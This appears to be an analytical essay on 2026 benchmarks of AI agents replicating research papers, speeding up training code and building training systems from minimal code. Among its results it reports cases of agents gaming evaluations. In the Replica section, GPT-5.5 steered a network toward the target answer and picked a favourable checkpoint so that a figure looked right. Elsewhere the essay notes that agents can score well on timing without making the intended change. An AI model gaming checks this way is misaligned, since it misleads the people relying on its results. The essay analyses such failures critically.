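The high scores of 2026 come from this version. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a Code-Dev score of 63.5%, averaged over five runs, but doesn't name the harness or the judge. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reports a Code-Dev score of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max in its model card of August 2026, averaged over three runs of up to 12 hours with BasicAgent, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

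| Model | Score on Code-Dev | Published by | Harness | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43.4% | OpenAI, 2025 | IterativeAgent | o3-mini |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | Moonshot AI, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7% | Moonshot AI, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | Moonshot AI, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | Alibaba, 2026 | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 |
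| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | Alibaba, 2026 | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | Alibaba, 2026 | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | Alibaba, 2026 | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Progress should therefore be measured from o1's 43.4%, not the 21.0% from the full test. Even from that baseline, the improvement in under a year and a half is very large. The best human attempts scored 72.4% on code items, although on only three papers and with an older judge. Current models plausibly write more of a paper's code correctly in 12 hours than a PhD student does in 48.

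Code-Dev scores say much less about the full test. For o1, the two were only weakly correlated (0.48, where 1 is a perfect relationship), and the best-fitting line was:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

At a Code-Dev score of 0.93, the line gives a full score of about 0.47. That is not a reliable estimate for Qwen3.8-Max, because the line describes a model that could hardly get its code to run. Current agents are much better at running experiments, as their MLE-bench scores show, so the true figure could be a good deal higher, but none of the 2026 scores in the table measures it.

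The leading models also rank differently on similar tests. On NL2Repo-Bench, where a model writes an entire software repository from a written description, Qwen reports 55.9% for its own model and 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen's model ranks higher of the two on PaperBench.

### How accurate the judge is

PaperBench uses a language model as its judge because a human expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission. To test the judge's accuracy, Starace and colleagues had people grade partial replications of five papers and compared the judge's marks with theirs. They used the F1 score, which penalises both wrongly passing an item and wrongly failing one. As the judge, o3-mini scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking and 1 for a perfect judge.

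The judge's accuracy was respectable overall but uneven. It scored 0.94 on results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code, the only kind of item that Code-Dev contains. This is unsurprising, because a logged number is easy to check against the paper, while a subtle error in a loss function can be hard to spot by reading the code. The OpenAI team itself considers it infeasible to establish that code is correct without running it. Code that looks plausible often fails tests that run it, including hidden tests for production frameworks.

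Claude Opus 4.6 is much newer than o3-mini and may well be a better judge, but Qwen doesn't report how closely Opus's marks agree with those of human graders. There is no obvious sign that Opus favours Claude models, as both Claude models in Qwen's comparison scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max. With an imperfect judge and only three runs, the 2.5-point difference between the top two models is very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

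A language model asked for its general impression of a replication can be far too generous, even if it grades the details fairly well. A detailed rubric protects against this error. For one submission, Starace and colleagues merged rubric items into larger and larger groups and asked the judge to grade each group. The submission scored 0.25 with all 361 items separate, 0.30 with 30 groups, and 0.93 with a single overall grade.

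### What the models may remember

The original code for almost all 20 papers is online. Starace and colleagues barred agents from using it, searched the agents' logs for forbidden addresses, and disqualified 10 of 646 runs as a result. But as with MLE-bench, the solutions may also be in a model's training data. The team thought this was unlikely to have affected models from early 2025, because the papers were so recent, and warned that it might affect later models.

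Newer models have training data from after the papers appeared. Claude Opus 4.8's, for example, runs to January 2026, about a year and a half later. Some of the rise in Code-Dev scores could therefore come from memory. Memory probably doesn't explain all of it, since the authors' repositories are often incomplete or contain bugs, and Starace and colleagues don't expect even these to get a perfect score. No Code-Dev result separates memory from improved ability. Testing agents on unpublished research questions avoids this problem, but it measures more than replication.

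*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from a newer set of tasks. Every agent it tested on papers published between 1990 and 2026 did worse on the more recent ones. The paper gives one possible reason as models' training data containing less about recent work. However, recent papers also use more computing power, which makes it harder to design a good small version of the experiment.

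### One figure in one hour

The 310 tasks in that study, called Replica, were made by the company Inherent and drawn from 100 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one of its results figures blacked out and has to run an experiment that recreates the figure. It has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200 GPU. Most of the original experiments need more than that, so the agent usually has to work out which parts it can shrink while still testing the same thing.

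A system that works from the paper is closer to an engineer's position than one taking EXP-Bench, a 2025 test that, according to Falck and colleagues, supplies most of a reference implementation and hides certain parts. Filling a gap in existing code is easier than working from the paper, because the surrounding code shows many choices the paper leaves out.

Replica's judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex. It can inspect and rerun the agent's code, and it scores five things: how closely the figure matches the original, how well the attempt supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment is the one the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent was honest. The overall score is the average of the five.

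Falck and colleagues used 242 of the tasks to train their own agent, Faraday, a small model with 27 billion parameters that decides what to do and hands the coding to GPT-5.5. On the 68 remaining tasks, which come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60%. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's alone. The paper also gives a figure of 73%, but that is for the tasks Faraday trained on. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds of automatic optimisation barely reduced its gap with Faraday.

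If a small model can improve a much larger one's results by directing it, writing the code is probably not the larger one's main limitation. The cases where Faraday had the biggest lead support this. One paper describes an agent that learns reusable skills in Minecraft, and the figure shows whether those skills help with new goals. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library of the skills needed for those goals, so it never tested the claim. Another task was to train a small network to produce a rhythm. GPT-5.5 chose starting values and added loss terms that pushed the network towards the answer, then picked a saved version that happened to show the right behaviour.

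These examples show how a figure can look right when the experiment behind it is wrong. An engineer who checked a rebuilt pipeline only by its output could be fooled in the same way. The examples are extreme and the researchers selected them by hand, so they aren't evidence of how often such errors occur.

Faraday's lead calls for caution because its training rewarded high scores from the Replica judge, which then graded it. Falck and colleagues did compare this judge with human experts, on ten tasks where it and a simpler judge disagreed most. Their figures imply that two human experts ranked a pair of attempts in the same order about 65% of the time, and the Replica judge agreed with a human about 60% of the time. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, the humans agreed with the Replica judge in 63% of cases, which could be chance.

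In a second study, experts ranked attempts without knowing which agent had made them. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings; random ranking would have put it first in about 14. But the researchers only included attempts that the judge had rated much better than the others. The study therefore supports the judge's clearest verdicts but does not show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

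### From a paper to a pipeline

These results are encouraging for anyone hoping to recover lost software from written descriptions. Current models can write most of the code for a method from a clear account of it, and on Replica they also run experiments and fill in missing details within an hour.

However, PaperBench's selection rules leave out much of what makes a pipeline hard to rebuild. The team excluded papers that required training across several machines, had a software framework as their main contribution, or lacked enough detail to replicate. They then asked each paper's authors to clarify whatever was still unclear. Someone rebuilding a pipeline after its developers had dispersed would not have those clarifications.

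The experiments are also tiny. The largest in Replica are eight extra tasks on which Falck and colleagues allowed up to eight hours on eight B300 GPUs, which Claude estimated was enough to repeat the original experiment at full size. That maximum of 64 GPU-hours is about one fifty-thousandth of what Beam's pre-training used. Faraday beat Claude on five of the eight tasks, but they had one attempt each, and nobody had checked the judge at that scale.

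Company reports on large models are less complete than good research papers. *Kimi K2.5* is fairly detailed for a company report. It describes how the engineers split the model across chips (16 ways by layer and 16 ways by expert) and gives the formula for the reinforcement-learning objective. But it doesn't give the values of the three constants in that formula. Some of the training examples came from "proprietary in-house expert models", which nobody could recreate from the report. It also covers the tools for monitoring and debugging the reinforcement-learning system in only three sentences.

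Rebuilding a pipeline is in one respect easier than replicating a paper, because the pipeline only has to train a good model, while a replication has to test the original claim with the original method. If the paper omits the constants in a formula, an agent can experiment to find any values that work. Low scores for matching a paper's results may therefore understate how useful an agent would be for rebuilding pipelines.

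The difficulty in rediscovering details that a paper leaves out is the amount of compute required. Faraday's training, which was small by industry standards, went through five stages. Along the way, the researchers changed the numerical precision, doubled the learning rate, switched to a stronger coding model and corrected the captions in 17% of the tasks. They also found that training collapsed after about 50 updates when credit was spread evenly over an attempt instead of going mostly to the steps that mattered. Falck and colleagues reported all of this. If they hadn't, another team could have rediscovered it with a modest number of GPUs, but the same kind of search on a model the size of Beam would tie up thousands.

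## Making existing training code run faster

Engineers usually keep making a training program faster after it works, because small gains in speed save a lot of computing time on a large run. A 10% saving on Beam's pre-training would have freed about 320,000 chip-hours. AI agents are already good at this kind of work. In one late-2026 test on production software, two-thirds of their scored attempts made the software more than 10% faster. Much larger speed-ups, such as the 52x that Anthropic reports for one of its models, come from starting code with far more room for improvement. Some faster programs no longer train the model in the same way, so a speed-up is useful only if the training still works.

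### The engineer's loop

To speed up a training program, an engineer typically repeats five steps:

1. Profile the program, which means recording how long each part of a training step takes.
2. Find the bottleneck, the part that holds up the rest. It could be a slow kernel, a slow link between chips, or a data loader that leaves the chips waiting.
3. Change the code.
4. Check that the model still learns the same thing.
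5. Measure the speed again under the same conditions.

Removing one bottleneck exposes the next, so the engineer then starts over.

Profiling comes first because the gain depends on how much time the slow part took to begin with. If a part takes a fraction p of the total time and an engineer makes it k times as fast, the whole program speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

An agent can write an excellent kernel and barely speed up the training run. If the kernel takes 20% of each training step, doubling its speed makes the step 1.11 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast kernel would make it only 1.25 times as fast.

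It is easy to mismeasure how a change affects training speed. *Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) followed three AI models as they tried to train the best model they could on a fixed compute budget. One change by Claude Opus 5 seemed to slow training down a lot. Opus found that its edit had invalidated a cache of compiled code, so the new run had spent extra time compiling. It repeated the comparison with the cache in the same state for both versions, measured almost no difference in speed, and kept the change, which had improved the model.

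The two weaker models were less careful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often changed several things at once, which made its results hard to interpret. Qwen3.7-Max changed one thing at a time, but many of the differences it measured were no bigger than the noise. This was a single task, so it illustrates good practice but doesn't show how often each model follows it.

### Small training programs

In Anthropic's test, a model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. The score is the speed-up over the starting code. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. It reports about 3x for Claude Opus 4 (2025) and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview (2026).

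The improvement between the two models is very large, but the comparison with people is less exact than it appears. The human figure is the time needed to reach 4x, and a person who kept going might get much further. A 52x speed-up is possible only if the starting code wastes nearly all of its running time. Speed-ups in tests on software that runs models also depend on the starting code. *InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports speed-ups of up to 8.08x, measured against a deliberately simple baseline.

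The company Prime Intellect instead tests how efficiently a model learns, by having agents look for a better optimizer in the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models. The leaderboard doesn't label its scores, but they are almost certainly the number of training steps a small model needs to reach a set loss, so lower is better. The baseline is 3,290 and the human record is 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closes 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the human record.

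| Model and harness | Best score | Gap closed | Score after 24 hours | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, prime-agent | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 | Not listed | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 2,974 | 45.8% | 3,135 | 713 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 963 | 6.1 |
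| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 185 | 1.1 |

No agent beat the human record, in contrast with the 52x result. People had already competed to improve this code, and even their record took only about a fifth fewer steps than the baseline.

Part of Fable 5's lead comes from its longer run. After 24 hours it had closed 41% of the gap, compared with 35.5% for Opus 5. Time and effort don't fully explain the results, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 and processed more than three times as many tokens, yet closed less than half as much of the gap. The table shows each model's best run. Prime Intellect does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

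### Production recipes

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tests agents on more realistic starting code. Each of its 20 tasks starts from an official recipe for training or running a current model on one to 32 chips. The agent has eight hours to make the recipe faster and may change any part of the software, from the launch settings down to the kernels. It submits its changes as a single package, which the graders install on clean machines. Their measuring program runs separately, so the agent's code can't alter it.

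Of the 130 scored results, 86 (66.2%) were more than 10% faster than the recipe. GPT-6 Astra achieved this on 16 of the 20 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.33x, and on average used less than half of its eight hours. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved it on eight of ten tasks, and Anthropic's safety filter ended its work on the other ten. Each agent had only one run per task, so small differences between models mean little.

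The 66.2% may also be slightly too high. Wu and colleagues found no new optimisation in seven of the 86 faster submissions, which may have beaten the recorded baseline through ordinary variation between runs. If those seven were not counted as faster, the share would be 61%.

### The four training tasks

Only four of the 20 tasks involve training, and the other 16 involve running finished models. Two of the four use reinforcement learning. Another uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and the last uses distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The agents have to speed up the complete training step, which for reinforcement learning includes both generating attempts and learning from them.

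Wu and colleagues also estimate the fastest that each task could run on its chips, based on their arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth:

| Task | Chips | Baseline, steps per hour | Estimated limit | Largest possible speed-up | Agent that failed the quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on maths, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 5.89 | 16.16 | 2.74x | GLM-5.3 |
| Fine-tuning, MiMo-7B-RL | 8 | 1,472 | 2,228 | 1.51x | Qwen3.8-Max |
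| Distillation, Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-8B | 16 | 53.8 | 78.8 | 1.47x | None |
| Reinforcement learning on images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 4.51 | 7.38 | 1.64x | DeepSeek V4 Flash |

Three of the four training tasks started above 60% of the estimated limit, while half of the inference tasks started below 20%. A 10% gain is therefore a bigger achievement on most of the training tasks, and the overall success rate of 66% may not apply to them.

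The paper doesn't give a speed-up for every training task, but its appendices contain enough data for a lower bound. Of the 26 scored training results, 14 came from submissions that changed how the program used memory during training, for example by changing which activations it stored and which it recomputed. Seven of those 14 were more than 10% faster, so at least seven of the 26 passed the threshold, and the true number could be much higher.

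Other attempts to speed up training were more modest. On the fine-tuning task, DeepSeek V4 Flash made the program check more often whether a piece of work had finished. Kimi K3 reduced the portions in which the chips process each batch from 2,048 tokens to 768. Only one of the seven submissions that adjusted portion sizes was more than 10% faster.

### Faster code that trains differently

A training program can easily become faster by skipping work. To catch this, the graders run the original and modified programs on the same saved batches, starting from the same model, and compare two numbers at every update.

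A wrong loss suggests an error in the forward pass. The gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, measures the overall size of the gradients for a batch. A wrong gradient norm can reveal an error in the backward pass before that error affects the loss.

For three of the training tasks, the loss has to stay within 2% of the original and the gradient norm within 15%. Some difference is unavoidable because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The image task has a stricter check that compares seven quantities. Wu and colleagues also tested the checks on programs they had broken on purpose, for example by leaving out the parameter updates or using the wrong learning rate.

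Qwen3.8-Max's version of the fine-tuning program ran 1.25 times as fast as the original but failed this check, so it scored zero. An engineer who looked only at speed would have accepted it. Three of the 26 training results failed in this way, compared with one of the 104 inference results. The numbers are small and the checks differ, but the results are consistent with training code being easier to break without noticing.

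A run can drift more than 2% from the original and still learn well, so failing the check doesn't prove that the final model would be worse. Finding out would require a much longer run. A run could also pass despite a fault that builds up slowly, because the check covers only 16 batches for the fine-tuning task and 64 updates for the maths task.

### Scoring against the hardware limit

A speed-up of 1.2x would be poor on code that could run ten times as fast and very good on code that could run only 1.5 times as fast. Wu and colleagues therefore also give each result a score that takes the limit into account:

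score = (baseline time − limit time) ÷ [(new time − limit time) + (baseline time − limit time)]

The fine-tuning task shows how this works. At 1,472 steps an hour, the baseline takes 2.45 seconds per step. The estimated limit of 2,228 steps an hour corresponds to 1.62 seconds. If an agent makes the program 1.2 times as fast, a step takes 2.04 seconds, and the score is:

(2.45 − 1.62) ÷ [(2.04 − 1.62) + (2.45 − 1.62)] ≈ 0.66

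The baseline scores 0.5 and a program that reaches the limit scores 1. Qwen3.8-Max's version would have scored about 0.71 if it had passed the check.

Astra averaged 0.667 over all 20 tasks, the highest of the six agents that completed the full set. This is a clear improvement on the official recipes but still well below the simulated limits, some of which real software may never reach.

### What agents do with a full day

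Astra often finished early, so it is natural to ask whether agents would benefit from more time. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Infrathon*, gave six models 12 hours for tasks about a single operation and 24 hours for larger ones. There are 25 tasks, and ten involve training:

| Scope | Training tasks | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | Attention in 4-bit arithmetic, a matrix multiplication for computing gradients, and an operation that moves tokens between GPUs | Useful operations per second |
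| One training step | Preference optimisation and distillation for a 1.7-billion-parameter model | Speed compared with a public library |
| A whole training workflow | Two kinds of language-model distillation, reinforcement learning on household tasks, and training for an image model and a video model | Usually improvement in the model per hour of training |

Claude Opus 5.5 won 17 of the 25 tasks and GPT-6 Astra won six. GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Flash each won one inference task, so Opus or Astra came first on every training task.

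The scores for whole workflows depend on more than the speed of the code. In three of the five tasks, the score is the gain in accuracy or success rate, in percentage points, divided by the hours of training. A program that gains ten points in two hours scores 5. An agent could raise that score by making the code faster, but also by stopping early, since models often improve most at the start. If the program gained six of its ten points in the first half hour, stopping there would score 12. These tasks therefore measure how well an agent sets up a short training run, and a long run may need a different setup.

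In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score during the second half of its allotted time. Most of these late gains were small, with a median of about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. Astra led overall after a quarter of the time, but Opus had overtaken it by the halfway point.

Hu and colleagues also compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, using the same total GPU time. The best short run reached 102.6% of the long run's score on single operations, but only 77.3% on whole workflows. This is probably because an agent can try a new kernel quickly, while improving a workflow depends on understanding several parts and building on earlier changes. The comparison used only two models and six tasks, three of them training tasks.

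Agents sometimes tried to finish before using all their time, and the harness prompted them to continue. After being prompted on the image-model task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found a way to load data while training was running and raised its score by 14%.

### Writing faster kernels

Agents' results look strongest on kernels, partly because a kernel is short and precisely specified. Opus won nine of the 11 single-operation tasks set by Hu and colleagues. On one training kernel, a matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, Qwen 3.8 Flash's code reached 296 trillion useful operations per second. GLM 5.3 Flash's code reached 118 trillion, although the model took almost twice as many actions.

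Kernels written by agents have also reached production software. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) describes a system of kernel-writing agents that won a contest at MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference. Developers have since applied the same approach to ten kernel tasks in SGLang, a widely used framework for running models, and merged some of the results.

A faster kernel does not always make the whole program faster, as the formula for overall speed-up shows. But among the submissions that Wu and colleagues examined, all 15 that introduced or tuned specialised matrix-multiplication code sped up the whole program by more than 10%. Those submissions often contained other changes too, which may account for some of the speed-up.

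The agents also made basic errors when testing kernels. GLM modified a function and then timed a different one with the same name. Qwen 3.8 Flash compared 20 settings for one kernel before discovering that a cache had made every trial run the same code. It repeated the tests, but an agent that missed such an error could spend hours choosing between identical programs.

### Beating the engineers' own solution

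In the tests described so far, an agent usually gets credit for any improvement on the starting code. Ding and colleagues set a higher bar. Their 85 tasks come from real training and inference software, and for performance tasks an agent scores nothing unless it beats a reference solution, often the change that the software's developers made. If s is the agent's speed-up over the starting code and r is the reference solution's, the score is:

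score = ln(s ÷ r) ÷ ln(r), with a maximum of 1

If the developers made the program 1.5 times as fast, an agent that also reaches 1.5x scores 0. An agent that reaches 1.8x scores 0.45, and full marks require 2.25x. Tasks that require a new function instead of more speed score 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Claude Opus 5 scored 56.4% on the training category, its second-highest category score, compared with 36.5% overall. Qwen3.8-Max came next with 43.9%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 39.9%. Because no task is worth more than 1, Opus must have earned some credit on more than half of the training tasks. The category mixes speed tasks with coding tasks, so the score doesn't show how much faster Opus's programs were.

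Opus did best, scoring 62.9%, when it had a complete system to speed up and could choose what to change. It scored 37.2% on individual kernels and 21.6% on larger coding tasks that span several files. This suggests that agents are better at improving a whole system than at adding to it.

The conditions were uneven, though. There were only ten whole-system tasks, and agents could submit up to 16 versions and keep the best, but they had only one submission per kernel. Hu and colleagues found that all 20 of the larger coding tasks had a limit of an hour and a half, while some others allowed four to six hours. Part of the difference in scores probably comes from these rules.

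### Why a working program is easier to check

A program that already works provides the right answer for any input, so an engineer can give the old and new versions the same batch and compare their losses and gradients. Sixteen steps of the MiMo fine-tuning task take under a minute at baseline speed, so an agent can test many ideas in a day. Success is also easy to define, because the new version should produce the same result in less time.

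Someone writing a training program from scratch has no original version to compare it with, so a bug that raises no error is much harder to notice. Finding it may require training a complete model and comparing that model with others. Judging a new implementation by reading it is slow and unreliable, as experience with PaperBench shows.

Comparing submissions with a reference doesn't catch every problem. Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) warn in *ISO-Bench* that agents can score well on running time without making the intended change, so they combine timing with a language model's assessment of the code. Hu and colleagues have GPT-6.1 Sol review each submission for a similar reason, although it is also one of the models they test.

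In one of their training tasks, this review caught a mistake that the public tests missed. The task is to write an attention kernel that imitates 4-bit arithmetic during training, so that the model adapts to the rounding that will be applied later. The instructions require the program to round certain values before adding them up. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both wrote programs that added first and rounded afterwards. The programs' errors were less than 40% of the permitted amount in every public test, but the reviewer rejected both because they no longer performed the required calculation.

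If a working pipeline survived a long pause in training, agents could speed it up and check each change against the original. If only written descriptions survived, engineers could build a slow, simple version, confirm that it trains a small model properly, and then use it as the reference for faster versions. They would still have to get the simple version right without anything to compare it with.

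## Building a training system from minimal code

Singularity-Bench is the closest test of writing a training system almost from scratch. Zhou and colleagues give agents a little starting code and compare the models the agents train with models from established human-built software. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, beat the human-built solution on two of the three training tasks and roughly matched it on the third. However, the runs were small enough for one machine, and the comparison was with published recipes, not with engineers working on the same problem.

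### Three training tasks

In every training task, the agent has a machine with four GB300 chips for twelve hours and no internet access. The tasks differ in what the agent starts with and what it has to produce:

| Task | Starting material | Goal | Human-built baseline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | nanoGPT and 8 million documents, already tokenized | A language model trained from scratch | The OLMo 2 recipe in Megatron-LM | Perplexity on private documents |
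| Mid-training | Llama-3.2-1B, Megatron-LM and about 700 billion tokens of text | A model that gains more from later reinforcement learning | The PRISM data mixture in Megatron-LM | Average accuracy on three tests |
| Reinforcement learning | GLM-4.7-Flash, a minimal framework and 655 practice tasks | A better coding agent | A Miles recipe | Average resolved rate on two sets of tasks |

OLMo 2 is a family of language models whose developers published how they trained them. PRISM is a 2026 study of which data to use in mid-training.

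The results for all 11 agents, in order of their pre-training score, were:

| Agent | Perplexity (lower is better) | Accuracy after mid-training | Resolved rate after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 12.77 | 0.319 | 0.533 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 12.89 | 0.201 | 0.517 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 13.33 | 0.178 | 0.530 |
| Kimi K3, Claude Code | 13.60 | 0.051 | 0.422 |
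| **Human-built baseline** | **14.17** | **0.175** | **0.539** |
| Kimi K3, Codex | 14.43 | 0.118 | 0.415 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 14.81 | 0.099 | 0.410 |
| GLM 5.3, Codex | 16.31 | 0.045 | 0.399 |
| MiniMax M3, Claude Code | 16.76 | 0.091 | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 17.58 | 0.155 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 20.67 | 0.134 | 0.437 |
| MiniMax M3, Codex | No model | 0.039 | 0.182 |

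The two Claude models and GPT-6.1 Sol are proprietary. The other models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Only one open-weight agent beat a baseline on any training task, and only in pre-training.

### Pre-training from nanoGPT

The agent chooses the model's size, and because the time is fixed, a larger model sees less text.

Opus 5.5 trained a smaller model than the baseline (1.15 billion parameters against 1.48 billion) on less text (21.6 billion tokens against 31.4 billion). The training run used about half as much computation, but the model reached a lower loss (2.55 against 2.65).

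Zhou and colleagues offer three plausible reasons, though they did not test them separately. First, Opus 5.5 used a newer optimizer, Muon, where the baseline used AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Second, it halved the batch size to about a million tokens, so its run made 1.4 times as many updates despite training on less text. Third, it used a different schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Engineers usually lower this rate towards the end of a run so that the model can settle. Opus 5.5 lowered it steadily to zero over the last 40% of training, while the baseline's rate was still a tenth of its peak with 1.3% of training left, and only then fell to zero.

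The agents differed mainly in how much computation they got out of the chips. PyTorch, the library they used, can compile a model's many small operations into a few efficient kernels, but the compiler supplied with the task did not support the GB300. Five agents patched the compiler and reached 795 to 923 trillion operations per second on each chip, while the other five that produced a model reached only 307 to 513 trillion. The agents that patched it also had the five lowest perplexities. Engineers restarting training on unfamiliar chips would run into similar problems, so it is encouraging that several agents solved this one without the internet.

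GPT-6.1 Sol did more computation than any other agent and left only 197 seconds of its time unused, but it finished behind both Claude models. It had fixed the size of its model before measuring how fast the chips could train it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex made a subtler mistake when applying a standard rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. It counted the embeddings as part of the model, so the model it trained was much too small.

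MiniMax M3 in Codex produced nothing. After 53 minutes it wrote a command in the wrong format, the harness treated this as the end of the session, and training stopped before the program saved a checkpoint.

The submission from GLM 5.3 in Codex had a bug that made its model generate each token after the first without access to the preceding text. The perplexity calculation used different code, so the bug did not affect that score. An automatic judge rejected the submission, but Zhou and colleagues accepted it after a manual review concluded that the bug was an honest mistake. Anyone rebuilding a pipeline would need to test the model's text generation as well as measure its loss.

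The agents' designs were conservative. None used the baseline's 8-bit arithmetic or divided the model into experts as Beam does.

### Choosing data for mid-training

Mid-training continues pre-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, often with a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The agent already has Megatron-LM here, so it doesn't have to write a training framework, but it does have to convert the finished model to another format. The task is mostly about data. Opus 5.5 trained on 13.2 billion tokens, about 2% of what was available.

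Every submitted model then goes through the same five hours of reinforcement learning on 43,000 problems in mathematics, coding and science. The score is the average accuracy on three tests that the agent never sees: AMC (competition mathematics), HumanEval+ (short programming problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.095 with no mid-training. The PRISM mixture raises the score by 0.080, and Opus 5.5's training raises it by 0.224, 2.8 times as much. The gap is too large to be chance, at least for these two models on these test questions. Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also scored above PRISM, but by margins that could easily be noise.

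The reinforcement learning was too short and gentle to teach the models much beyond how to format an answer, so models that could already do this had a big advantage. Opus 5.5 trained its model on complete worked solutions with verified answers, presented them in the same way as the reinforcement-learning problems, and ended each in a form the graders would accept. In a test, an early version wrote whole programs where the graders required functions, so Opus 5.5 added examples with functions.

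Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did the opposite, removing the reasoning and keeping only short answers. Their models rarely ran out of space but solved only 9 to 11% of the AMC problems, while Opus 5.5's model solved 28.6%. On the science questions, no model did meaningfully better than guessing.

Opus 5.5 showed real engineering skill in working out what the next stage of training needed, but PRISM was a weak comparison for this skill. More than half of PRISM's tokens were ordinary web text and code, and nobody had filtered its reasoning examples to fit the graders' format. A competent engineer who had read the task instructions would probably have filtered them, so the win is less impressive than it looks from the numbers.

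Three agents made the model significantly worse. Kimi K3 in Claude Code taught its model to reason at length but not to finish, so 78% of the model's AMC answers hit the length limit. GLM 5.3 in Codex trained on the wrong kind of program, and its model never produced code in a form the graders could run. Four agents used between 1.7 and 4.2 of their twelve hours. Some misread the clock or decided too early that they were done, and some ended the session while training was still running.

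### Building a reinforcement-learning system

The reinforcement-learning task requires the most system-building of the three. The agent starts with a minimal framework and a ready-made program that runs commands in a sandbox. It has to connect these to software that generates attempts, scores them and updates the model. Each attempt has many turns, and in each turn the model issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. In the baseline, one attempt can take up to 90 minutes, so a badly organised system will make very few updates in twelve hours.

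The final score averages the resolved rate on 73 terminal tasks and on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. The model trained with Miles resolved 48 of the terminal tasks and 42 of the bugs:

(48 ÷ 73 + 42 ÷ 100) ÷ 2 = 0.539

Opus 5.5's model fixed 45 of the bugs, and its score of 0.533 implies that it resolved 45 of the terminal tasks. The untrained model scored 0.384. Across both sets, Opus 5.5's model and the Miles model each resolved 18 tasks that the other missed, so there is no sign of a real difference between them.

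Opus 5's score of 0.517 is similar but may be less useful. Its model resolved 50 terminal tasks, the most of any run, which means it fixed only about 35 of the SWE-bench bugs, compared with 33 for the untrained model. The training seems to have improved performance on tasks like the practice ones but helped little with other software.

Seven of the eight open-weight agents ended with a model that was not measurably better than the untrained one, because of faults that did not cause crashes. Most of them had working loops that generated attempts and computed updates, and five collected between 1,870 and 3,845 attempts.

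One of these faults was rounding. Many of the updates were about 0.000001 in size, but in BF16, the 16-bit format used for the model, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Adding 0.000001 to such a parameter therefore leaves it unchanged, however many times the program repeats the addition. The usual remedy is to keep the 32-bit master copy that Rajbhandari and colleagues include in their memory estimate. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both did this, while Opus 5 made its updates larger instead. Kimi K3 in Claude Code restarted each cycle from a 16-bit copy and lost almost all of the model's training.

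Other open-weight agents made different mistakes:

- Both Kimi K3 agents reloaded the optimizer in a way that stuck the learning rate at an early value.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex submitted a model after a single update, and its export program silently left out the experts it had trained.
- MiniMax M3 in Codex trained almost entirely on attempts by the original model and removed the command outputs from the records. Its model fixed only nine of the SWE-bench bugs.

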